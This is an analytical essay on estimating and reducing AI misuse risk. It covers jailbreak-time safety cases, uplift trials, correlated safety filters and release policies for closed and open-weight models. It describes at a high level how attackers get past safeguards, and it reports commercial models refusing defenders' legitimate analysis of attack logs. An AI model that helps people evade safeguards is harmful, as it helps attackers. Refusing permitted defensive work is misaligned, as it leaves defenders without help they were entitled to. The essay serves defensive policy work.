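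| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Skilled and ordinary attackers both succeed more often with type B than with type A. The defender, who sees only the totals, concludes that type A is the problem, but it looks more dangerous only because skilled attackers have mostly been using it. If stronger defences against type A made everyone switch to type B, and each group's success rate with type B stayed the same, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29 to about 49 per cent.

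The 91 per cent figure rests on 11 attempts, so in real life it would be weak evidence. But a real developer could be misled in the same way. It might find that most successful misuse comes through its service for retraining models, when the reason is that its most capable abusers happen to prefer that service. Closing the service would help if those abusers had no other way to misuse the model, but could do harm if they switched to a method that worked better for them and that the developer couldn't monitor.

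### Protection that draws people into danger

The factors can depend on one another even when nobody intends harm. Better flood protection encourages building on the flood plain, which leads to greater damage. Researchers call this the levee effect, and the National Research Council lists it among the deeper uncertainties of flood risk. The houses that developers built behind the town's new reservoir were an example.

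The average yearly loss doesn't show how much damage a single flood can do. Suppose the town builds an embankment that stops all but the largest floods, so that water reaches the houses once in 200 years instead of once in 50. Reassured, developers increase the number of houses from 1,000 to 4,000. The average yearly loss is still $1.2 million (0.005 × $800 million × 0.3), but a single flood now does $240 million of damage instead of $60 million, which the town may not be able to afford.

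Brown and Cox suspect that terrorism insurance has a similar effect. A US law protects the owners of private infrastructure from losses after an attack, which gives them less reason to strengthen their buildings beforehand and may leave attackers with more attractive targets. In disaster terms, a measure that adds to coping capacity can increase vulnerability, which can then increase the hazard. A hospital might make the same mistake if it put off replacing its old software because it heard that AI companies had become much better at blocking misuse.

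The levee effect shows that disaster planners also have to watch for links between the factors. Their problem is usually easier to manage, because house-building is slow and visible and the council can forbid it. House-builders are also not trying to defeat the levee, whereas an attacker searches for whatever the defender has overlooked and may hide the search.

### Planning for the attacker's response

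One alternative to the formula is to model the attacker's decision explicitly. Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker with the least damaging option:

Choose the defence d that makes Loss(d, a(d)) as small as possible

Here a(d) is the attack that suits the attacker best once defence d is in place. Suppose two hospitals share a security budget, and a successful attack would cost one $10 million and the other $5 million. An attack on a hospital that gets none of the budget is certain to succeed, and each 10 per cent of the budget that a hospital receives lowers the chance by 10 percentage points. Spending everything on the larger hospital makes it safe, so the attacker targets the smaller one and the loss is $5 million. Splitting the budget equally also gives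 an expected loss of $5 million, this time at the larger hospital. If the larger hospital gets two thirds, an attack on either has an expected loss of about $3.3 million. The attacker then gains nothing by switching targets, and no other division gives a lower expected loss.

Security agencies have used similar models to plan checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, assign air marshals to flights and schedule Coast Guard patrols. The models need a correct account of what the attacker wants and knows, and they usually assume that the attacker calculates perfectly. Ezell and colleagues regarded game-theoretic models as another method with its own limits.

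*Beyond Best Response* (2026) tests what happens when attackers don't calculate perfectly. In a simulated computer network of 16 nodes, one defence was based on the assumption that attackers always choose their best option and break ties in the defender's favour. Against several kinds of attacker who didn't always choose this way, the defender's score ranged from −77.55, the predicted score, to −78.87. A defence that allowed for imperfect choices did only slightly better, partly because the two defences protected much the same nodes.

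In that simulation, a wrong assumption about how attackers choose made the outcome less than 2 per cent worse for the defender. That is reassuring about attackers who make mistakes or settle for a good enough option. It is less reassuring about the attackers Brown and Cox worried about, who choose well and know something the defender doesn't.

For those attackers, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the best worst case across a range of plausible attacker behaviour. In their example of plans A and B, the range could be the three possibilities for what the attacker learns. The worst case is then 612,000 expected deaths if the defender prepares heavily for A, 342,000 if the defender prepares heavily for B, and 144,000 if the defender prepares lightly for both. A defender who does not know what the attacker knows would therefore prepare lightly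 for both, without having to guess how likely each possibility is.

If the attacker turns out to have learned nothing useful, however, preparing lightly for both leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than preparing for B. The result also depends on which behaviours the defender considers plausible. Leaving one out can leave the defender unprepared for it, while including every imaginable attacker spreads the defence too thinly to protect anyone well.

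Some measures reduce the need to predict attackers. The National Research Council reports that the US emergency management agency cut the weight of the threat estimate in some grant decisions from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the results would depend less on assumptions about who might attack. Brown and Cox would go further, spending less effort on guessing where the risk is greatest and more on finding the investments that best help infrastructure keep working or recover quickly. A hospital with tested backups and a way to treat patients using paper records is better off whether the attacker used a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight model.

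Adaptation can also help the defender. An attacker who learns that an attack is unlikely to succeed may call it off, whereas a flood does not respond to a town's published plans. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders could encourage this by revealing credible information about their research and countermeasures. But a more determined attacker may use the same information to work out what to avoid, so a hospital might sensibly announce that it can restore its records within a day, but not disclose which of its machines still run old software.

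## Can the factors be measured and multiplied?

Nobody can measure "hazard" directly. Researchers can, at least in principle, count attempted attacks, test how often a model gives dangerous help, and compare what people achieve with and without it. A chain from the first attempt to the final damage keeps these quantities apart:

Expected harm = N × [g × s₁ + (1 − g) × s₀] × D

N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, and g is the chance that an attempt gets dangerous help from the model. The chance of success is s₁ with that help and s₀ without it. D is the average harm from a successful attack.

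| Link in the chain | Society-level factor | Model-level factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Hazard | Hazard |
| Chance of getting help | Hazard | Exposure and vulnerability |
| Chance of success | Hazard, or vulnerability if the target's defences decide the outcome | None |
| Harm from a success | Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity | None |

Severity is the hardest quantity to assign to just one of the three factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika count it as part of the hazard. This works for floods, because an engineer can measure the water's depth before estimating the damage. Cyberattacks have no comparable measure, so analysts usually state their severity in dollars or deaths, which already reflect how many victims were within reach and how badly they suffered. Suppose an attack cost 40 hospitals $1 million each. An analyst who enters $40 million as the severity and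 multiplies it by the 40 exposed hospitals counts the hospitals twice and gets $1.6 billion.

### Added risk and total risk

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time without AI and 5 per cent with it. Safeguards block the AI's help in 80 per cent of the attempts, and the attackers carry on with those attempts without it.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes a year |
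|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 × 0.02 | 0.20 |
| AI without safeguards | 10 × 0.05 | 0.50 |
| AI with safeguards | (2 × 0.05) + (8 × 0.02) | 0.26 |

AI adds 0.30 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.06 with them. The safeguards therefore remove 80 per cent of the added risk, often called the marginal risk, but only 48 per cent of the total, which falls from 0.50 to 0.26. Even perfect safeguards could not remove more than 60 per cent of the total, because attackers would still succeed 0.20 times a year without AI.

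Both percentages are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk the release would add, while a health ministry has to prepare for every attack, whether or not AI played a part. If a developer advertises an 80 per cent reduction in "risk" without saying which kind, the ministry may expect far fewer attacks than will occur.

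### From tests of safeguards to a limit on risk

A developer may find g the hardest part of the chain to estimate, because attackers can keep trying until they get help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore measures how much time an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards, rather than whether the attacker gets help.

The paper's imaginary developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests like those a real attacker would need to make. Paid testers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after a given time. When a tester's account would be banned, the developer adds a time penalty instead so that the tester can keep working. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

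The results go into an "uplift model". Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, both without AI and with an unguarded model. They also estimate how long novices would be willing to keep trying. Safeguards then shift the curve for the unguarded model to the right:

Chance of success with safeguards after (r/Q + E) days = Chance without safeguards after r/Q days

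Here r is the number of answers the novice has obtained, Q is the number of requests a day, and E is the time spent getting past the safeguards to get those answers. The novice makes the same progress, but later.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day. With an unguarded model, the work takes 20 days. If safeguards add half a day per answer, it takes 70. If 30 per cent of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5 per cent for 70, the safeguards stop most of those who would otherwise have finished. A universal jailbreak that takes one day to find and then works on every request would add one day instead of 50, and the safeguards would stop hardly anyone.

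The developer averages novices' chance of success across the different lengths of time they persist, then multiplies that average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. It subtracts the risk that would exist without the model, and releases the model only if the result is below a limit it has set. It keeps testing after release and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast approaches the limit.

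A simulation tests whether a promise to respond within a month is fast enough. In a run with example figures, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices still need time to carry out their plans. A response within a month would be too late for a harm that takes two days.

### Which assumptions carry the argument?

The limit on risk holds only if the testers are at least as capable as the novices they stand in for, the test requests resemble real ones, and the safeguards tested resemble those in use. The developer must also be right that novices following one known route are the only serious source of added risk. The calculation leaves out skilled groups and novices using a route that nobody considered. In the sample argument, the only evidence for several of these claims is expert judgement.

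The uplift model makes further simplifications. It assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year, but a published jailbreak could help many people at once and tempt others to start. It assumes that AI affects risk only by saving time, which leaves out the possibility that AI helps an attacker cause more damage. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, although a real attacker would probably skip a question that the filters guard closely and look up the answer elsewhere.

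*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false and proposes choosing inputs that overstate the risk. This can produce a valid upper limit, but multiplying the inputs also multiplies the overestimates. If five inputs are each twice as high as they should be, the result is 32 times too high, and a developer might withhold a model that is safe enough to release. The paper warns against "crying wolf" and describes its uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its main contribution is to show which numbers a developer would have to defend.

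### What do uplift studies measure?

The largest public laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), compared success with and without AI. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured s₁ and s₀ but not the chance of getting help past safeguards.

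Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. They made less progress when they relied on the models to choose DNA fragments and reagents, because the models often got these wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

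So few people finished that the main result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

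Applying that range to the invented 2 per cent baseline gives a success rate with AI of between 1.5 and 5.2 per cent. Ten unguarded attempts a year would then produce between 0.05 fewer and 0.32 more successes than without AI. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on computer-based tasks. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

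Both studies used leading models from around mid-2025, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, a fourfold rise in test scores would not justify multiplying an attacker's overall chance of success by four, because an attack that needs both a correct design and laboratory skill can still fail in the laboratory.

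Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence about g. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. But they were answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack, and a developer's filters may treat the two differently.

Attack plans are closer to what developers fear, though experts can judge them only by reading them. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had a model from the start, another had only public tools such as web search, and a third began without the model and later used it to revise their plans. Experts who did not know which group had written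 a plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological plans. Good instructions add little if the person could have found equally good ones online.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Part of the chain it informs |
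|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work with and without AI | Success in practical steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to biology problems with and without AI | Success in knowledge tasks, and indirectly the chance of getting help |
| Gupta and colleagues | Experts' ratings of attack plans made with a model or with public tools | Success as experts judge it on paper |

None of them measured how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful one would do.

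### Added to what?

The added risk also depends on the baseline. A developer can compare its new model with an existing one instead of with no AI, which makes sense if attackers can already use the existing one. A new model that raises their success rate to 5 per cent adds nothing if another model already does the same. But a series of such comparisons can hide a large change. If six releases each raise the success rate by half a percentage point over the last, the rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, although every developer can truthfully report a small increase. A regulator would need to compare new models with the no-AI baseline as well.

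### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate every link except access. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the financial damage.

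To estimate the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps such as breaking in, moving through the network and encrypting files. They asked experts for the probability of each step given that the attacker had completed the one before. This avoids part of Cox's objection to multiplying factors that depend on one another, provided the experts can estimate these probabilities.

Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. An AI model playing five expert roles made them for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

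With the best AI of 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell in the other two, partly because the AI estimator gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures. For the one scenario that both the humans and the AI model assessed, the humans predicted a much larger increase in losses, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sound advice given that eight of the scenarios rest on the AI model's estimates.

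No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. If AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, their success rate and the damage per successful attack by 20 per cent each, the expected loss would roughly double (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.1). A trial that measured only success rates would show only a 20 per cent increase.

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, because determined people could still jailbreak the leading models. They suggest multiplying by a probability of access once safeguards improve. By mid-2026, FAR.AI's tests had found such large differences in the cost of jailbreaking that it would be hard to defend setting this probability to one for every model. The probability may still be close to one for anything an open-weight model can do.

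### Two filters that miss the same things

Estimating the chance of getting help becomes harder when a developer uses several safeguards. How much a second one adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first:

Share that gets past both = Share that gets past the first × Share of those that also gets past the second

Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1 per cent of harmful requests get past both. If half of what gets past the first filter also gets past the second, 5 per cent get past both. An attacker who keeps trying, with the same chance each time, has an even chance of getting through after about 69 attempts at the 1 per cent rate and about 14 at the 5 per cent rate.

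Two filters often fail together. A developer may have trained both on the same examples, so both may miss the same disguises. Attackers also look for requests that get past the whole system, and they keep the ones that work. Testing each filter separately and multiplying the results will then make the system look safer than it is. The developer should test the second filter on attacks that have already beaten the first.

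The share of harmful requests that get through also depends on how the filters are arranged. In the less compute-intensive designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic, a light check passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter, so anything the light check misses never reaches the larger one. If each independently missed 10 per cent of the harmful requests it checked, 19 per cent would get through. The developer can make the light check very sensitive because the larger filter corrects its false alarms.

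The same kind of dependence can make the rest of the chain inaccurate. As with identity checks, safeguards that stop mostly novices may reduce the added risk by a much smaller percentage than they reduce attempts. The 80 per cent reduction in the invented example therefore holds only if the attackers who are denied help would have gained as much from it, on average, as those who get it.

### Dividing by the ability to cope

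Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer an extended version of the formula that includes recovery:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

As the ability to cope shrinks towards zero, the risk grows without limit. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this result for existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover, and describe the risk as "limitlessly great".

Taken literally, the division makes such risks impossible to compare. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance and one with an even chance would both carry infinite risk, and a safeguard that cut either chance by 99 per cent would leave the risk infinite. This conflicts with another argument in the same guide. Hendrycks and Mazeika value each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, because it makes permanent failure ten times less likely. That improvement matters only if it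 lowers the risk.

The division also gives absurd results for ordinary harm. A hospital with no backups, no paper records and no outside help may lose everything it has, but it cannot lose more than that. One alternative is to multiply by the share of the damage that recovery fails to prevent:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability × (1 − c)

Here c ranges from 0 (no ability to recover) to 1 (complete recovery). When c is 0, the hospital suffers the full loss but no more. INFORM's formula avoids the problem similarly, by multiplying by a score for lack of coping capacity.

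Hendrycks and Mazeika can answer that their equation is notional and reasonably gives special weight to permanent harm. An analyst can give extinction that weight by assigning it an extremely large loss, and still count a smaller chance of extinction as better than a larger one.

### When nobody knows the odds

A formula without infinities still needs probabilities, and Zanotti and colleagues argue that for some AI systems there may be none worth using. They distinguish risks with known odds, such as a bet on a fair die, from risks that analysts can describe only with a range of probabilities. The third and most uncertain category is "severe uncertainty", where people may be able to list the possible outcomes but not say how likely they are, and sometimes can't complete the list.

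General-purpose AI often belongs in this last group, because people can adapt it to tasks its developers never planned for. Anyone could foresee that people would jailbreak a code-writing model to produce malicious software. Zanotti and colleagues ask how anyone could have put a probability on this before many people were using the model.

Their argument applies to some parts of the chain more than others. Researchers can run trials to estimate success with and without AI, and a developer can keep testing its safeguards. But nobody can measure by experiment how many people will attack a hospital next year, or how much damage a new kind of attack will do. When human experts assessed the scenario for Murray and colleagues, their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the no-AI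 baseline it was supposed to build on.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that data on rare and severe harms are sparse or missing, and that a numerical score can seem more precise than it is. A single figure such as "$43 million a year" would hide most of the experts' uncertainty.

### Why estimate at all?

A developer can often compare two safeguards without knowing how many attempts there will be or how much harm a success would cause. Testing the links that the safeguards change is often enough, as long as neither safeguard affects the other links. In the invented example with ten attempts, denying help to 80 per cent of them removes 80 per cent of the added risk, whether there are ten attempts a year or 10,000 and whether a success costs $1 million or $1 billion.

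For decisions that do need the whole chain, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Analysts would also write down the evidence and assumptions behind each band. Such an estimate can settle a decision even when it is very wide. The figures here are again invented:

| Link | Low estimate | High estimate |
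|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 3 | 30 |
| Share that gets help | 10% | 40% |
| Increase in the chance of success | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Harm from a success | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Added harm a year | $0.3 million | $600 million |

The highest total is 2,000 times the lowest. Even so, a safeguard that halves the added harm is worth buying at $100,000 a year, because it saves at least $150,000. It is not worth buying at $1 billion a year, counting the legitimate work it blocks, because it saves at most $300 million. At $10 million a year, the estimate doesn't show whether the safeguard is worth buying, but it does show which information would help most. The top of the range is ten times the bottom for both attempts and harm, so narrowing either range would help more than another trial of success rates.

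A developer that releases a model without estimating the risk has still judged it acceptable, and the uncertainty remains. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may not realize that one expects three misuse attempts a year and the other expects 300.

The bands cover only the attacks that somebody thought to include. If a model enables a kind of attack missing from the list, the true harm could be far above the highest estimate, even if the analysts chose their ranges carefully.

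## Where should defensive effort go?

A government with a few million dollars for defence has to decide how to divide it, even if its estimates of harm are rough. If harm were exactly the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and spending on one left the others unchanged, the government could derive an exact rule for dividing the money. That rule contradicts the common intuition that the largest factor deserves the most money. It also needs correcting when attackers can switch from one AI model to another.

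### What the product formula recommends

In a product, a 10 per cent cut in any factor lowers the risk by 10 per cent. The government should therefore spend its next dollar on whichever factor that dollar can shrink most in proportion to its present size. It has found the best division when one more dollar would buy the same proportional cut in each factor:

Cut in H ÷ H = Cut in E ÷ E = Cut in V ÷ V

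If a dollar would cut vulnerability by a larger proportion than it would cut hazard, moving a dollar from reducing hazard to reducing vulnerability would lower the risk. This rule assumes that each extra dollar spent on a factor achieves less than the one before, which is usual when people make the cheapest improvements first. A factor that is very expensive to reduce may deserve no money.

Suppose that each successive $1 million cuts what remains of a factor by these invented percentages:

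| Factor | First $1 million | Second $1 million | Third $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Exposure | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Vulnerability | 20% | 15% | 10% |

With $3 million, the government should spend $1 million on exposure and $2 million on vulnerability, which leaves 47.6 per cent of the original risk (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85). Spending $1 million on each factor would leave 50.4 per cent, and spending everything on vulnerability would leave 61.2 per cent. A fourth million would cut the remaining risk by 10 per cent, whichever of the three factors it went to.

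The table doesn't give the size of any factor, and the government doesn't need to know it. A yearly number of attacks and a share of damage have different units, so their sizes can't be compared. Even if 95 per cent of hospitals run flawed software, that justifies spending on repairs only if they reduce risk cheaply. A long-neglected factor often has cheap improvements left, but it is then a priority because of the low cost, not because of its size.

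Any legitimate work that a safeguard blocks has to count against it. The percentages also have to describe the whole factor, which includes attacks that would succeed without AI as well as the risk that AI adds.

### When attackers can switch

Blocking attackers from one model reduces the hazard less if they switch to another. In another invented example, 100 attackers can each use a guarded model, which gives them a 4 per cent chance of success, or an open-weight model, which gives them 3 per cent. They all choose the guarded model, so four succeed on average. If the guarded model blocks them all and they switch to the open-weight model, three still succeed on average.

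The developer of the guarded model then blocks 90 of them. If those 90 give up, the remaining 10 achieve 0.4 successes on average. If all 90 switch to the open-weight model, they add 2.7 successes, for a total of 3.1. Alternatively, the organisations under attack could improve their defences so that an attack is half as likely to succeed whichever model the attacker used.

| Measure | Expected successes if blocked attackers give up | Expected successes if they all switch |
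|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Block 90 attackers from the guarded model | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Halve the chance of success by either route | 2 | 2 |
| Do both | 0.2 | 1.55 |

Blocking cuts risk by 90 per cent in one case and 22.5 per cent in the other, although the developer would see the same results in its own tests. Halving the success rate cuts risk by 50 per cent in both cases. Blocking therefore cuts risk more only if fewer than about 59 per cent of blocked attackers switch.

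Measures that work against every route, such as repaired software and tested backups, keep their value when attackers can substitute one model for another. Similarly, in Brown and Cox's example of the two attack plans, light preparation for both plans did better than heavy preparation for one when the attacker could investigate first.

Blocking can still be the better choice when attackers' alternatives are poor. If the open-weight model gave attackers only a 0.5 per cent chance of success, blocking would cut expected successes to 0.85 even if everyone switched to that model. Blocking also works well against people who are easily discouraged, such as those who would try an attack only if a chatbot made it simple.

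Hardening can also be too slow. Suppose the 100 attackers try every year and the improved defences take four years to install. Over five years, hardening prevents two successful attacks, both in the last year, while blocking prevents 4.5 even if every blocked attacker switches. Hardening may also be impossible, as with a new disease that has no vaccine.

A measure that covers every route to one target also doesn't stop attackers from choosing another, as in the example of the ten hospitals.

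### Whom does a restriction delay?

Defenders who can't use a restricted model have to find a substitute, and switching to it often takes time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders. Sophisticated attackers might steal the restricted model, copy its abilities by distillation or wait for a foreign competitor to publish a similar one. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers have fewer of these options, so a restriction could delay defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop.

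In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ. The capability that an immediate release would add to a group, compared with restriction, after t years is:

Added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and the other term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. Commey's illustrative figures put the average wait for a substitute at about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, the attackers would have a 39 per cent chance of still having no substitute, and the defenders 50 per cent. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps the defenders more.

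A restriction that is nearly useless against a foreign intelligence service can still be worth keeping because of opportunistic attackers, so its weakness against the intelligence service doesn't show that release is safer. Commey also considers these opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is freely available and would rarely find a substitute on their own. They therefore get almost the full benefit of a release.

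Developers can compromise by giving chosen defenders the model first and publishing it later. This produces a real head start only if the defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before publication. The chance of that is:

Chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders install protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the restriction in years. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year restriction succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and even a permanent restriction would barely improve on that. Reducing the defenders' time to six months would triple the chance to 33 per cent. In such a case, funding repairs improves the chance of success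 far more than extending the restriction.

Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open-weight release with default safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, defender-first release in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 8 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32 per cent with wider ones. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure, above all how quickly attackers find substitutes and how quickly defenders install protection.

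### A capability that only a few closed models have

Developers' own safeguards are most effective while attackers have few alternatives. Securing the model's weights comes first, because anyone who steals them can avoid the other controls. If the weights are secure, identity checks, monitoring and rapid patches can cover every user. Vetted defenders should have access during this period, because restricting other users' access has lasting value only if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses.

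The advantage may last less than a year. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. The institute had less evidence about long, realistic attacks than about narrow tasks. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, an international agenda for AI safety research, puts the general lag at three to twelve months, depending on the capability (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

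Developers pay for vetting and lose sales to the people they exclude. But restricted access also protects their subscription income and keeps customers dependent on them. Commey points out that these gains remain even when the restriction does nothing for security, so a developer may keep the restriction longer than the public interest requires. An outside review with a fixed date would guard against this. Commey would also tie the end of a defender-first period to results, such as tested patches and protected systems.

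Refusals can also hinder defenders. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face recommended that commercial models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready to run themselves.

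### A planned open-weight release

A developer preparing to publish a model's weights has the most influence before publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes risk reduction as moving "upstream to pre-training and outward to the broader ecosystem". Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

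Some researchers consider filtering the training data among the most durable defences for open-weight models. They also want developers to test a model before release by retraining it for harmful purposes, so that the decision to publish it is based on what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. A capability that would be acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

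Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones: green, where the developer publishes the weights with ordinary precautions; yellow, where it restricts access or releases the model in stages; and red, where it suspends the release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and finally as downloadable weights. Z.AI's business depends on being able to publish models, so it has an interest in where the lines between the zones are drawn.

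The length of each stage matters as much as the order. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after offering it as a service in July 2026. Under Commey's illustrative rates, an 11-day head start would give defenders about a 7 per cent chance of installing protection in time, compared with 70 per cent for a year.

Once the weights are public, filtering protects people only until someone restores the missing knowledge and shares the result. A model's size can slow this down. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so most lone attackers can't run it, though most small hospitals can't either.

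Before release, the developer pays for filtering, testing and any delay. Afterward, much of the cost falls on the websites that host the model, the companies that adapt it and the people who have to defend against its misuse. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and causes harm. A developer that doesn't expect to pay for such harm has less reason to delay a release.

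### A capability that anyone can download

Adding safeguards to a new model achieves little when attackers already have an equally useful model. Hosting sites can remove versions altered for crime, but copies will remain elsewhere. Money is then best spent on protecting the people and systems under attack and on controlling anything else an attacker needs.

*Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on AI that needs little computing power, recommends identifying and guarding the raw materials and datasets that attacks depend on. For example, a model might design a virus, but somebody still needs a laboratory to make it. The paper concedes that finding these critical points is difficult and requires cooperation between many industries. It also warns that companies may lack the money and skilled staff to defend themselves, even in fields where defence has a theoretical advantage.

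Governments can influence the supply of materials through their own spending. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a requirement in the US government's AI Action Plan that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders thoroughly. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the rule protects the public only if it leads nearly all suppliers to screen every customer.

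Repairs, screening and backups can remain useful for years and through several generations of AI models, but they need upkeep. Hospitals, water companies, DNA manufacturers and taxpayers pay most of the costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that they may spend too little because each organisation bears its own costs while the benefits are spread across society. A hospital that keeps its computers running during an attack spares neighbouring hospitals a rush of patients, but those hospitals don't contribute to its security budget.

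Governments can encourage defensive work with tax credits, purchasing rules or a promise to buy a product, such as a new vaccine, once somebody develops it. Liability and insurance can also shift the cost of harm towards the organisations best able to prevent it. AI developers could contribute by paying a levy or giving free access to defensive tools, since their models helped create the need for them.

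### Who argues for which priority?

Writers disagree about priorities partly because they have different situations in mind. The case for removing capabilities early is strongest for a planned open-weight release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call careful filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release", and Tse and colleagues largely agree. Neither group considers filtering sufficient. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which capability.

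Developers of closed models tend to favour several layers of safeguards. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who take this approach, wrote in April 2025 that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal but had "remained elusive technically", and that it might damage useful abilities too much. Additional layers add less protection when the same attack defeats several of them.

The Federation of American Scientists also calls technical governance, which includes controls on computing power, model weights and dangerous capabilities, "a key first line of defense". It recommends building resilience for when prevention fails, but warns against using resilience as an excuse to tolerate hazards that developers could have prevented. If governments concentrated on hospitals' backups, for example, developers might feel less pressure to fix their models.

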